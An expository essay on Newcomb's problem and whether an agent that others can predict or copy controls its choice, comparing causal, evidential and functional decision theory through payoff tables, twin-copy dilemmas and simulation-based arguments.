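# Whether an agent that others can simulate controls its own decisions

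## What it means to control a decision that someone else can compute

When someone can work out what an agent will choose and act on the answer before the agent chooses, it is not obvious whether the agent still controls the decision. If it does, there is a further question of whether it also controls what the other party does. Decision theorists, game theorists and philosophers of free will all study versions of these questions, but they do not all mean the same thing by control.

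A decision procedure is the rule or program that turns an agent's information into a choice. An instance is one physical run of that procedure, so a chess program open on two laptops has two instances. Simulating an agent means running its decision procedure, or a close model of it, to see what it chooses. A predictor is anyone who makes a reliable forecast of the choice.

A predictor can work without simulating the agent. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a predictor who measures people's height, weight and head size, looks up their age, birthplace and school grades, and relies on statistical patterns. A predictor can also reason about the agent, like the one in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016), who knows the rules of the game and what the agent believes about them, and uses this to work out the agent's best move.

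### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor with a strong record examined the player and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. The player knows all this except the forecast. Nobody can change the contents after the boxes are filled, and the player then has plenty of time to think. Neal regards this time as essential, because thinking done before the predictor filled the boxes might have influenced the forecast.

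| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the player makes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing it. One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so the agent takes one box. It would do the same if the predictor were only slightly better than a coin toss. If *R* is the accuracy, the two acts tie when *R* × 1,000,000 = (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which gives *R* = 0.5005.

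Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Taking a box has no effect on what is already in it, so the player evaluates both acts using the same probability *q* that the million is there. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more at every value of *q*, and the predictor's 90% accuracy does not affect the comparison.

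Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, with 39.0% accepting or leaning towards two boxes, 31.2% towards one, and nearly 31% giving some other answer. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* record 1,071 responses to the question; another 714 participants skipped it or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

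### Three senses of control

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which can refer to different relations. The most familiar is causal control, which A has over B if changing A, while holding fixed everything that A does not cause, would change B. Someone who turns up a thermostat has causal control over the radiators. The player in Newcomb's problem has causal control over which boxes they take, but not over the contents, which the predictor has already settled.

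Two events are subjunctively dependent when both depend on the output of the same computation, whether or not either causes the other. For example, two clerks in different towns might use the same official formula to work out the tax on identical incomes. If the formula had given a larger sum, both bills would have been larger, even though neither clerk influences the other. If Newcomb's predictor ran the player's own decision procedure, the player's choice and the contents of the opaque box are related in the same way. Functional decision theory (FDT) builds on this relation. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes it. The relation is much harder to find if the predictor relied on birthplace and school grades, because such a forecast doesn't repeat any of the player's reasoning.

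An agent has guidance control over a choice when the choice comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. A woman hears a forecast of rain and takes her umbrella, which she would have left at home if the forecast had been dry. Her husband, who knows her habits, could have predicted that morning what she would do. She still has guidance control over taking the umbrella, because his knowledge doesn't change how she came to take it. She has no control in any of these senses over whether he bet a colleague that she would take it, unless he placed the bet by working through her reasoning. In that case his bet depends subjunctively on her decision, and whether such dependence amounts to control worth having is disputed.

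### Which way control runs

An agent usually controls an outcome by acting first, and it acts because of the response it expects. In Newcomb's problem the response comes first. Before the player chooses, the predictor has either put a million dollars in the box or left it empty, because of what the player was going to do. A one-boxer reasons as if the usual order still held, treating the million as a response to taking only one box. A two-boxer replies that the million cannot be a response to the choice, because the predictor acted before the player chose.

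Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, called the predictor "the seer" and asked what causes what in the puzzle. The puzzle specifies only a record of correct forecasts, which many arrangements could produce. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* works through ten of them, most of which it credits to Mackie.

In some of these arrangements the player has ordinary causal control over the money. The seer might always put the million in and then remove it through a trapdoor when the player reaches for both boxes, or might play many rounds with the same person and learn from each. Backward causation would also give the player causal control. Leslie (1991) observed that there would be no paradox if the player knew that one-boxing caused the earlier prediction. After conversations with the philosopher Huw Price, a writer in the New Statesman (2025) accepted this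 solution, arguing that quantum mechanics requires backward causation or at least permits it. But if quantum mechanics only permits backward causation, that is weak support for the claim that the player's choice affects what is in the boxes, and Nozick in any case excluded influence backwards in time from his version.

A seer who used hypnosis would reverse the relation between prediction and choice by first deciding whether to fill the box and then making the player choose to match. The seer's record would be flawless without any forecasting, and the player would lack even guidance control. The player would get more money by taking both boxes, but would be unable to choose to do so. Advice about what to take would be similarly futile if the seer read the player's psychology infallibly because character rigidly fixed every choice, since the advice would come too late to change the choice.

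In other arrangements, the best choice depends on timing. If players can shape their characters before the seer examines them, they should become people who take one box. If the seer is fallible and players can fool him, Mackie thought the best character would be one that looks like a one-boxer's, starts out intending to take one box and changes its mind at the last moment. The philosopher Simon Burgess divides the problem at the point when the predictor finishes gathering information. Before then, players can influence the forecast and should commit themselves to one box. Afterwards they should take both, but by then most of the money is already won or lost. Neal reports Wolfgang Spohn's view that the player has in effect decided before the prediction, even without having considered the question, and that later reflection only reveals a latent opinion. Neal objects that people do reconsider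 their opinions and reach quite different ones.

Finally, the predictor's record might be due to luck, or to a kind of hypnosis or psychology that a player can occasionally escape. Then two-boxing is reasonable, though hard to carry out when the million is there.

Mackie concluded, in a passage that Neal quotes, that no conceivable situation satisfies everything one would naturally take the paradox to specify. Neal disagrees and offers his statistical predictor as a situation that could exist with present technology. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Mackie had a highly accurate seer in mind, whereas Neal's predictor needs only enough accuracy for EDT and CDT to conflict, and the arithmetic above shows that very little is enough. Neal himself thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts, which in his view changes what CDT recommends.

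### What the story leaves out

The physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford trace the quarrel to a missing line in the story. Let *y* be the player's choice and *g* the predictor's guess. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, note that the joint probability of the two can be factored in two ways:

*P*(*y*, *g*) = *P*(*g* | *y*) × *P*(*y*)

*P*(*y*, *g*) = *P*(*y* | *g*) × *P*(*g*)

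The two factorizations are equivalent in probability theory, but they describe different games once each party sets one of the factors. In the first game, the predictor sets *P*(*g* | *y*), which is how closely the guess follows the choice, and the player sets *P*(*y*). The player does best by taking one box if the predictor is accurate. In the second game, the predictor sets *P*(*g*), the chance of each guess, and the player sets *P*(*y* | *g*). The player can't see the guess, so must use the same probabilities whatever it was, and does best by taking both boxes.

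Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and the player decides by tossing a fair coin. The player then takes two boxes 90% of the time when the guess was "two boxes", but only 10% of the time when it was "one box". The choice therefore varies with the guess, which the second game rules out. This conflict disappears only if the player settles on one act with certainty. The player can also limit the predictor's accuracy, which the predictor was supposed to set. If the player takes both boxes with probability 3/4, whatever the guess, even the best predictor is right only 75% of the time.

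The proof works for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring. It also doesn't depend on time. The mathematics would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice, from someone who had watched the player choose. A two-boxer in that version would have to assume that a player can hide the choice from an observer. According to Wolpert and Benford, the two-boxer makes the same assumption in the original problem, but less visibly.

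Another version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, states the two-box reading as *P*(*y*, *g*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*g*), which means that choice and guess are statistically independent. Neal's reply addresses this equation. If the guess is independent of the choice, the predictor has no skill, but Newcomb's problem is defined by the predictor's skill. Two-boxers also don't need to assume independence. The prediction can be correlated with the choice without being caused by it, and CDT handles such a case by evaluating both acts with the same unconditional probability, the *q* of the earlier calculation.

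Neal is right that a causal decision theorist can accept that the predictor is correct 90% of the time, expect to find the opaque box empty, and still take both boxes. Wolpert and Benford's argument supports only the narrower claim that a correlation between the choice and the guess, however strong, does not by itself show which party is adjusting to the other.

Weber's agent assigns a probability *p* to the predictor's being able to revise the contents of the opaque box after seeing the choice. One-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing when *p* × $1,000,000 is $1,000 or more, so a probability of one in a thousand is enough. Below that threshold, the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor, who can do the same calculation, has left the opaque one empty. Above it, the agent takes one box and finds the million. The predictor is right every time in either case, so its accuracy doesn't show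 whether the predictor is following the agent or the agent is following the predictor. A two-boxer can fairly object that the original problem stipulates that *p* is zero, and that Weber has reintroduced a causal link it ruled out. The model is still useful because it shows how much the choice depends on whether the predictor can revise the contents, which the record of past forecasts cannot reveal.

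Three questions help separate these relations wherever one party predicts another. First, who fixes the agent's response function, meaning what it would do for each thing it might hear or see? Newcomb's player does so through character and reasoning, unless the predictor is a hypnotist who controls the player. Second, who picks what the agent sees? In Newcomb's problem the predictor fills the boxes, but the rules keep the opaque one closed, so the player can't learn the forecast before choosing. Third, which party's choice does the other take as given? Game theorists call that party the leader, and it need not move first. One-boxers treat the player as the leader even though the player moves last, while two-boxers take the predictor's move as given because it lies in the past.

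## Two copies of one program in separate rooms

Newcomb's problem does not specify how the predictor makes its forecast. In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case that avoids this gap by replacing the predictor with an exact copy of the agent.

The agent is a deterministic AI system, so its program and inputs allow only one output. It wants money for itself and does not care about its copies. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, place the copy far away, and show both the same simulated room, with a whiteboard and markers. Each must either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. They are so far apart that even a signal travelling at the speed of light could not tell either one what the other had chosen before it made its own choice.

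| | Copy sends | Copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent's payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the forecast. The game is also a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains $1,000 by taking, whatever the other does, but both do far better if both send than if both take. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems share this structure.

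Suppose the agent thinks its copy is 99% likely to take the $1,000. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent uses the same probability for both options. Sending is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Taking adds a certain $1,000, for a total of $11,000. Taking is worth $1,000 more whatever probability the agent starts with, so both copies take, and each ends up with $1,000.

Carlsmith objects that the agent should expect $1,000,000 if it sends and $1,000 if it takes, not $10,000 and $11,000. The two copies run the same program on the same inputs, so they will choose alike unless a computer malfunctions. A causal decision theorist can answer that the two sums are meant for comparing what each act would add to a situation the agent cannot affect, which includes the copy's choice, and not for forecasting what the agent will receive. Lewis held this view, and thought it rational to take the sure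 gain even when both partners were certain that they would decide alike.

### The whiteboard and the mirror

Carlsmith illustrates the connection with the whiteboards. The agent can make words appear on the copy's board by writing them on its own, and they will be there when the two meet afterwards. It can also make the copy dance or press a button by doing so itself. But it couldn't make the boards differ, even if someone offered it ten million dollars, because every trick that occurred to it would occur to the copy too. Tossing a coin in the simulated room wouldn't help, since the coin would land the same way in both rooms.

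Carlsmith first calls the copy the agent's puppet, then notices that the agent is equally the copy's puppet and concludes that neither is a puppet. Each writes what it decides to write. Each has guidance control over its choice, as the woman with the umbrella does. If sending delivered $10 instead of $1,000,000, a sensible program would take the $1,000 in both rooms.

This relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it. Suppose the authorities make the copy on Monday and the agent chooses on Friday. What the program would do with Friday's inputs was already determined on Monday, although perhaps nobody had worked it out. Running an untouched Monday backup on those inputs would produce the same choice the agent makes on Friday. Carlsmith grants that the agent doesn't change anything about Monday. He thinks it still decides what will always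 have been true of the Monday program, much as any agent in a deterministic world decides a future the past already fixed.

Thirty years earlier, Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* described a traveller who touches what looks like a gigantic mirror and feels flesh instead of glass. His universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure opposite is his double. When he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills another, so he seems to have twice the power he thought he had.

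Leslie says that the traveller throws only one stone and his double throws the other. If the traveller sees a snake creeping up on his double, he runs because he knows that another snake must be creeping up on him, and the double runs out of his own fear. Still, the traveller can ensure that the second bird dies by throwing at the first. Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causation" and stresses that it is reciprocal, since the double also ensures the first bird's death. He extends it to murder, where each of them causes one death and ensures two, and he finds no very strong reason to treat responsibility for the second death as entirely different morally. But there are still only two deaths in total, so any power the traveller has over the other half of the universe cannot be added to his double's.

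### Who controls whom

In Carlsmith's account, the person has control. The agent in one room controls what happens in the other without causing it, and we have to broaden the everyday idea of agency to include this.

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks the case seems magical only because Carlsmith uses "you" for a single instance. In his view, if two instances match in every detail, there is no further fact about which one is really the agent. The agent acts in both places, and nothing has to pass between them.

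Soares also distinguishes a person from the decision procedure they use, which is much smaller than a whole mind and can run in many more places. In his view, the procedure controls what comes after any of its instances, but nothing before the earliest one. If Newcomb's predictor worked through the player's reasoning, it ran an early instance of the player's procedure before the box was filled. The procedure therefore controls the contents of the box, although the player who later stands in front of it does not.

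Soares's example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both pursue a stag, but a hunter who goes alone does better with a hare. Two people facing each other across a room might do the same short calculation and both choose the stag. Soares would say that the calculation controls both of them and that neither controls the other. If each instead had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical drawings, their drawings would probably differ, because much more of each person's character would go into them.

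Carlsmith replied that he would still feel he was controlling something far away, because he identifies with his whole self. He added that the disagreement might be about the best way to talk, and asked whether Soares controls the output of his own algorithm. Soares answered that the algorithm controls him, but allowed that people who are still wavering between decision theories put much more of themselves into the choice.

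Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, identifies the agent with the algorithm, because an agent's policy can determine which instances exist as well as what they do. He imagines rooms numbered 1 to 5, in which copies of one agent write a whole number on a blackboard. A room has an occupant only if its number is within one of the number written. If the algorithm writes 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If it writes 7, all five rooms are empty. A copy in room 3 can hardly control whether room 3 has an occupant. Nesov concludes that the instances carry out the algorithm's decision but don't control one another, or themselves as a group. He admits that this leaves awkward questions about which algorithm one is and what is running it. An algorithm that takes too long to decide can also lose control of some of its instances.

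All three accounts favour sending the million, so the case of exact twins gives no reason to prefer one. They differ when two agents share only some of their reasoning. Soares's account has the advantage of explaining why, in that case, the choice of stag matches but the drawings don't. It also fits the reciprocity that Carlsmith and Leslie both noticed. Neither twin is the leader, because neither takes the other's choice as given and responds to it. The authorities choose what both twins see, and their shared program determines how they respond.

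### The rule in functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turn this idea into a rule by altering the rule for CDT. They write the two as follows:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E[*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

Here *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, *x* is what the agent has observed (Obs), and *V* is the value of the outcome. "Argmax over *a*" picks the act with the highest expected value (E). The operator "do" sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. A CDT agent sets the variable Act, which is its physical act. An FDT agent sets a variable that stands for the output of its decision procedure on the information it has. The procedure's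 name therefore appears on both sides of the equation. This is harmless because an agent can name the output before it knows what the output is.

For the twins, an FDT agent draws a graph with one variable for the output of the procedure that both copies run. Arrows lead from this variable to each copy's act, and from the two acts to the money. If the agent sets the output to "send", both copies send and it receives $1,000,000. If it sets the output to "take", both take and it receives $1,000, so it sends. A CDT agent's graph has no arrow from its own act to the copy's, so it considers the copy 99% likely to take under either option.

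Subjunctive dependence, the relation between the two clerks' tax bills, justifies the arrows from the procedure to both rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. What a scribe copies from a calculator in Paris also depends on the sum, and in this case the dependence is causal as well. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours match but don't depend on each other, because buying a green calculator in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

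The rule leaves open who controls whom. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of a shared function for simplicity, and take no position on whether such functions exist apart from the things that compute them. One could equally say that the two copies depend on each other. Levinstein and Soares are similarly careful in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), the peer-reviewed statement of the theory. They say that all instances of a function vary together in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines when it deliberates.

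### Correlation and control

A critic may object that this is only correlation. The two copies behave alike because the authorities copied one program into two places, and neither copy's choice affects the other.

Defenders reply that they don't treat every correlation this way. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that makes people love smoking and, separately, usually gives them fatal cancer. Smokers die more often, but smoking doesn't harm them. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking therefore smokes, because the lesion doesn't work through anyone's decision procedure and wouldn't go away if the procedure had a different output. Leslie makes a similar distinction. If one man swallows twenty aspirins to cure himself and another swallows twenty to kill himself, neither ensures what the other does, since the resemblance doesn't come from any basic similarity between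 them. Nor does an agent's behaviour ensure the shared causes that produced it, such as the genes that twins share.

Leslie also considers an actor who tries to imitate the player and nearly always succeeds. The player's choice would then cause the actor's. The player could still draw a four-cell table and reason that taking is better whatever the actor does, but this would be a bad way to choose. The argument works only if the choices are disconnected, and a two-boxer needs a further reason to think that choices with no causal connection count as disconnected.

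These replies show that the twins' choices are connected in a way that matters for deciding, but not that one twin controls the other. Ordinary control has a direction, as with the thermostat and the radiators. The relation between the twins has none, so the critic is right to resist calling it control. The word better describes what the procedure does to both rooms, which is how Soares and Nesov use it.

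### The choice the program does not make

A deterministic program gives only one output for a given input, which makes it hard to reason about the output it doesn't give. Dweomite, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, supposes that both copies have taken the $1,000 and considers two claims about what would have happened if the agent had sent the million. One is that its copy would have sent it too, and the other is that its copy would still have taken the $1,000. The code implies that the agent takes the $1,000, so "the agent sent" contradicts the premises. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so both claims are provable. Carlsmith rules out the two mismatched outcomes as impossible, but by the same standard only one of the matching outcomes is possible.

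Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT agents must reason from impossible suppositions. They point out that mathematicians do this comfortably when they ask what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. But they concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), thinks the problem is more serious. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336, he arrives at one without atoms or electrons, which doesn't help him work out what a copy would do with its money.

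The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why FDT needs the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who sends in this situation. Such agents are possible, so the supposition involves no contradiction. If the agent also holds fixed that the authorities copied it perfectly, then the copy sends as well.

That seems a good solution for the twins. Both sides have to consider an output that the code rules out, but they disagree about what stays the same when they do. A causal decision theorist holds the copy's output fixed. As long as the agent doesn't know its own output, it can consider either option without noticing a contradiction. Not knowing its output protects a program less if it searches for proofs about that output, because it may act on an if-then statement that is true only because its "if" part is false.

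### Whether two machines run the same procedure

FDT also assumes that there are facts about which algorithm a machine runs, and MacAskill doubts this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign only where the ordinary one would not. If the sign means "negative" abroad too, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If it means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines themselves determines which reading is correct. FDT's advice would then depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read a predictor's outputs, because that choice determines whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm.

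One could reply that the notation doesn't matter, because anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows. But if physical states can be matched to computational ones loosely enough, very many things run very many algorithms. In MacAskill's example, part of the US economy happens to match the agent's procedure, so an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

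The decision theorist Abram Demski, replying to a draft of MacAskill's critique, accepted that a successful theory must avoid this result and that nobody has yet shown how. He added that anyone who thinks an organism suffers because of the computations going on in it must also believe there are facts about which computations those are.

The objection is weak for exact twins. They run the same code on the same inputs, so any way of reading the outputs in one room applies just as well in the other. An eccentric reader could call the copy's act something else, but the copy's million still arrives when the agent sends the money. The objection is much stronger when the predictor's machinery is very different from the agent's.

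### Imperfect copies

Real agents rarely have exact copies. Carlsmith considers twins with small copying errors, some randomness in their surroundings, or hats of different colours. These twins might write different words on their whiteboards but still usually make the same choice about the money. A difference that bears directly on the decision could matter more. For example, an agent might see a light that means its copy has already chosen, when the copy saw no such light. Some people who would otherwise cooperate might then decide that it is too late to affect anything.

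Control should presumably weaken as the copies come to share less of their reasoning. Soares suggests dividing an imperfect case into the part where the prediction is accurate and the part where it isn't, deciding what to do in each, and weighing the answers by their probabilities. The twins show how such a division could work, with shared reasoning in place of accuracy. Let *s* be the probability that the copy's choice comes from the same computation as the agent's. Otherwise, let the copy send with some probability *q* that the agent's choice doesn't affect. The two options are then worth:

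Sending: *s* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *s*) × *q* × $1,000,000

Taking: (1 − *s*) × *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms containing *q* cancel, so sending is better when *s* is above 0.001, the same threshold at which Weber's agent switches to one box. Even a very imperfect copy can therefore make sending the better choice, at least when the prize for matching is a thousand times the sure gain.

Finding *s* is difficult because observed agreement doesn't reveal it. An unrelated program that takes the $1,000 in 99% of cases, whatever anyone else does, will match 99% of the time with an agent that takes it, although *s* is zero. A copy that shares the agent's reasoning one time in a thousand and otherwise tosses a fair coin will match the agent only 50.05% of the time, although its *s* is exactly at the threshold.

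Even a crude predictor may share a little of an agent's reasoning. MacAskill describes one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. He thinks an FDT agent would have to treat this as mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggests a weak but real connection. Suppose a tenth of Scots heard the same fairy tale as children and it still shapes how they choose. If one of them had reached a different answer, the others might have too, although they might be too few to change the predictor's forecast.

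MacAskill also objects that, if a mechanical process gradually became more like a predictor, FDT's advice would at some point flip because of a tiny physical change. Demski answers that any theory that maximizes expected value has such tipping points. That is a fair answer only if dependence comes in degrees, as *s* does, because the value of sending then rises smoothly and only the choice jumps. If a process either runs the agent's procedure or doesn't, the value would jump too.

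In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares said that working out these dependencies from observation was perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. A critique from June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, questions whether there is any fact about how other functions would differ in the impossible world where the agent's own function gave a different answer. Demski is more hopeful that agents could learn something like these dependencies by experiment. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it directly controls its opponent than to discover that the two run on separate computers. But he doubts that methods designed to find causes would detect such dependence in a principled way. The robot's opponent, running the same tests, would also conclude that it directly controls the robot.

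## A simulation that cannot tell itself from the original

Neither twin can tell whether it is the original or the copy, but this hardly matters to them, because both face the same choice with the same consequences. Self-locating uncertainty, or not knowing which of several instances one is, matters much more when the instances' choices have different effects.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might make the forecast by simulating the player, so that the simulation has the same thoughts in front of what look like the same two boxes. Anyone deliberating there must then consider that they might be the simulation. The simulation chooses first, and the predictor fills the opaque box only if the simulation takes that box alone. The real player chooses afterwards, too late to affect the box's contents. A causal decision theorist who might be the simulation therefore has an ordinary causal reason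 to take only the opaque box.

Several people had this idea independently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in a November 2005 blog post and concluded that he could take the million and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, made the same argument and mentioned that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on it twenty years earlier. Neal worked the argument out in full in August 2026. He finds it strange that philosophers had written about simulating the player without seeing the consequence. Lewis, for example, suggested in 1979 that the way to predict his choice was to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament, but didn't ask how he would know that he wasn't the replica.

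A mathematics student rediscovered the idea in *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. A commenter objected that it lets a choice affect the past. The student replied that the simulation's choice affects only what the predictor does next, and that the real player's choice doesn't affect the predictor at all. Another commenter compared the player, who doesn't know their place in the sequence of events, to someone who knows they descend from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. This uncertainty doesn't mean that a choice affects the past.

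The idea also weakens an old argument for taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whatever the friend sees, they would tell the player to take both boxes if the rules let them speak. Neal replied that the friend might not be there, if the predictor simulated only the player, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking one box. This reply works only if the friend is as unsure as the player about being real, because a friend who knew that both of them were real would still recommend taking both boxes.

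### The threshold for taking one box

Neal lists what the real player receives in each of four situations, which differ in whether the person choosing is real or simulated and whether the other instance takes one box or two.

| | Chooser is real, simulation takes one | Chooser is real, simulation takes two | Chooser is simulated, real player takes one | Chooser is simulated, real player takes two |
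|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is no longer better in every column. The last row shows that the gain from taking one box depends only on whether the chooser is real, and not on what the other instance does. Let *c* be the chooser's credence, or degree of belief, that they are the simulation. The expected gain is then:

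*c* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *c*) × $1,000

This is positive when *c* is greater than 1,000/1,001,000, or 1/1001. A CDT agent who cares about the real player's money should therefore take one box if it thinks the chance that it is the simulation is greater than one in 1,001. This threshold is slightly lower than the one in a thousand that applied to Weber's agent and the imperfect twins, because this agent gives up the $1,000 only if it is real.

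Neal sets *c* at one half, assuming that nothing the chooser knows is evidence about which instance they are. For a CDT agent, one-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing, whatever the predictor's accuracy. For an EDT agent, Neal finds that it is worth $999,000 × *R* more, where *R* is the accuracy, so both theories favour one-boxing.

### Whether the player could be a simulation

The argument assumes that the simulation has experiences that a real person couldn't distinguish from their own. Neal accepts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so he thinks a detailed enough simulation would be conscious. Someone who thinks the simulation would have no experiences can rule out being the simulation, since they know they have experiences. Neal says such a person should treat the simulation like any other statistical method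 and take both boxes.

It is also uncertain whether anyone could build such a simulation of a human. Classical physics would allow it in principle, but quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. Nobody knows whether thought depends only on coarser features of the brain that a machine could measure. Neal suspects that, for some people, even a very similar simulation could have a significant chance of choosing differently from the player.

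An AI system on a digital computer is much easier to copy. If its surroundings are also digital, a predictor can run a duplicate on a faster machine and get a perfect forecast. Neal doesn't assume that his answer carries over to this case, because it isn't clear how many minds are involved. Two computers running the same program on the same inputs might produce two conscious beings or only one. If they produce two, he asks whether a single computer that does every operation twice to catch errors also produces two. If they produce one, he asks whether a barely perceptible difference in colour between the artificial rooms would be enough to produce two.

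The simulation must not be able to tell that it is a simulation. Suppose a sign in its room identified it as one. It could take one box, so that the predictor put in the million, and the real player, seeing no sign, could take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. The forecast would be wrong, so a predictor who wants to be accurate has to keep the player uncertain about whether they are simulated. A player who knows that the predictor can simulate people might also wonder whether any real player or money exists, a doubt that Neal mentions but sets aside.

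### Whether the simulation wants the money

The predictor presumably ends the simulation once it has its forecast, so the simulation never receives any money. If the simulation doesn't care what the real player gets, it gains nothing from either choice. A chooser with this attitude should act as if they were real, and a CDT agent then takes both boxes. If they are equally likely to be real or simulated, two-boxing is worth $500 more to them on average, because it gains them $1,000 if they are real and nothing if they are simulated.

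Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real player's, and he doubts it is even coherent. He argues that because people change from minute to minute, anyone who didn't care about people who closely resemble them would have no reason to care about their own future self. But people usually care about their future selves because those selves will continue their lives, and the real player doesn't continue the simulation's. Neal gave a simpler answer in his 2006 paper. If the player always meant to give the money to a good cause, both instances want the cause to receive it, even if neither cares about the other.

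Carlsmith considers this selfishness consistent. Decision theorists don't usually tell agents what to want, so if a defence of CDT works only for agents who care about their counterparts, selfish agents still take both boxes. The twins are selfish in this way, and being unsure which twin it is gives a CDT agent no reason to send the money.

### Predictors who don't simulate

The third assumption is that the predictor does simulate the player. The student argues that any reliable predictor almost certainly must, because if it couldn't follow some process inside the agent, the agent could use that process to make an unpredictable choice. For a similar reason, Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor must simulate the player. A player's choice might depend on whether an old memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks, and he sees no way to predict this without simulating both the player and the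 room.

Carlsmith thinks a predictor might instead use genes or observe many people similar to the player, which is plausible at 90% accuracy. Weber's predictor, who works out a rational agent's best move, shows that even perfect accuracy doesn't require a simulation, although this method works only on players who reason perfectly. A record of correct forecasts is therefore some evidence that the player may be a simulation, and the evidence is stronger when the player's choices are harder to predict.

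If the predictor relies on how often people of various kinds take one box, and not on a simulation, the player can't be the predictor's simulation, and Neal thinks they should take both boxes. His argument starts with the smoking lesion problem and supposes that the lesion affects which decision rule people use, not how much they enjoy smoking. Deciding to smoke is then bad news about someone's health, because it suggests they have the lesion. Neal says they should smoke anyway, since abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion.

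He then imagines a predictor who makes a single forecast for everyone in Toronto. Players know that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians would take one box, and that the predictor fills every opaque box in the first case and none in the second. Players who consider the two figures equally likely and themselves typical should infer an 80% chance that the million is there if they decide to take one box, and a 20% chance if they decide to take both. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so anyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than anyone who takes one.

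In the original problem, the predictor makes a separate forecast for each player, and one-boxers do leave richer on average. To cover that case, Neal describes a town of Norwegians and Italians with a predictor that is right 80% of the time and might be using church membership, library loans, restaurant orders or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if a player could learn exactly how their choice was connected to the forecast, they should clearly take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible set of connections, he concludes that the player should also take both boxes when they don't know which set is real.

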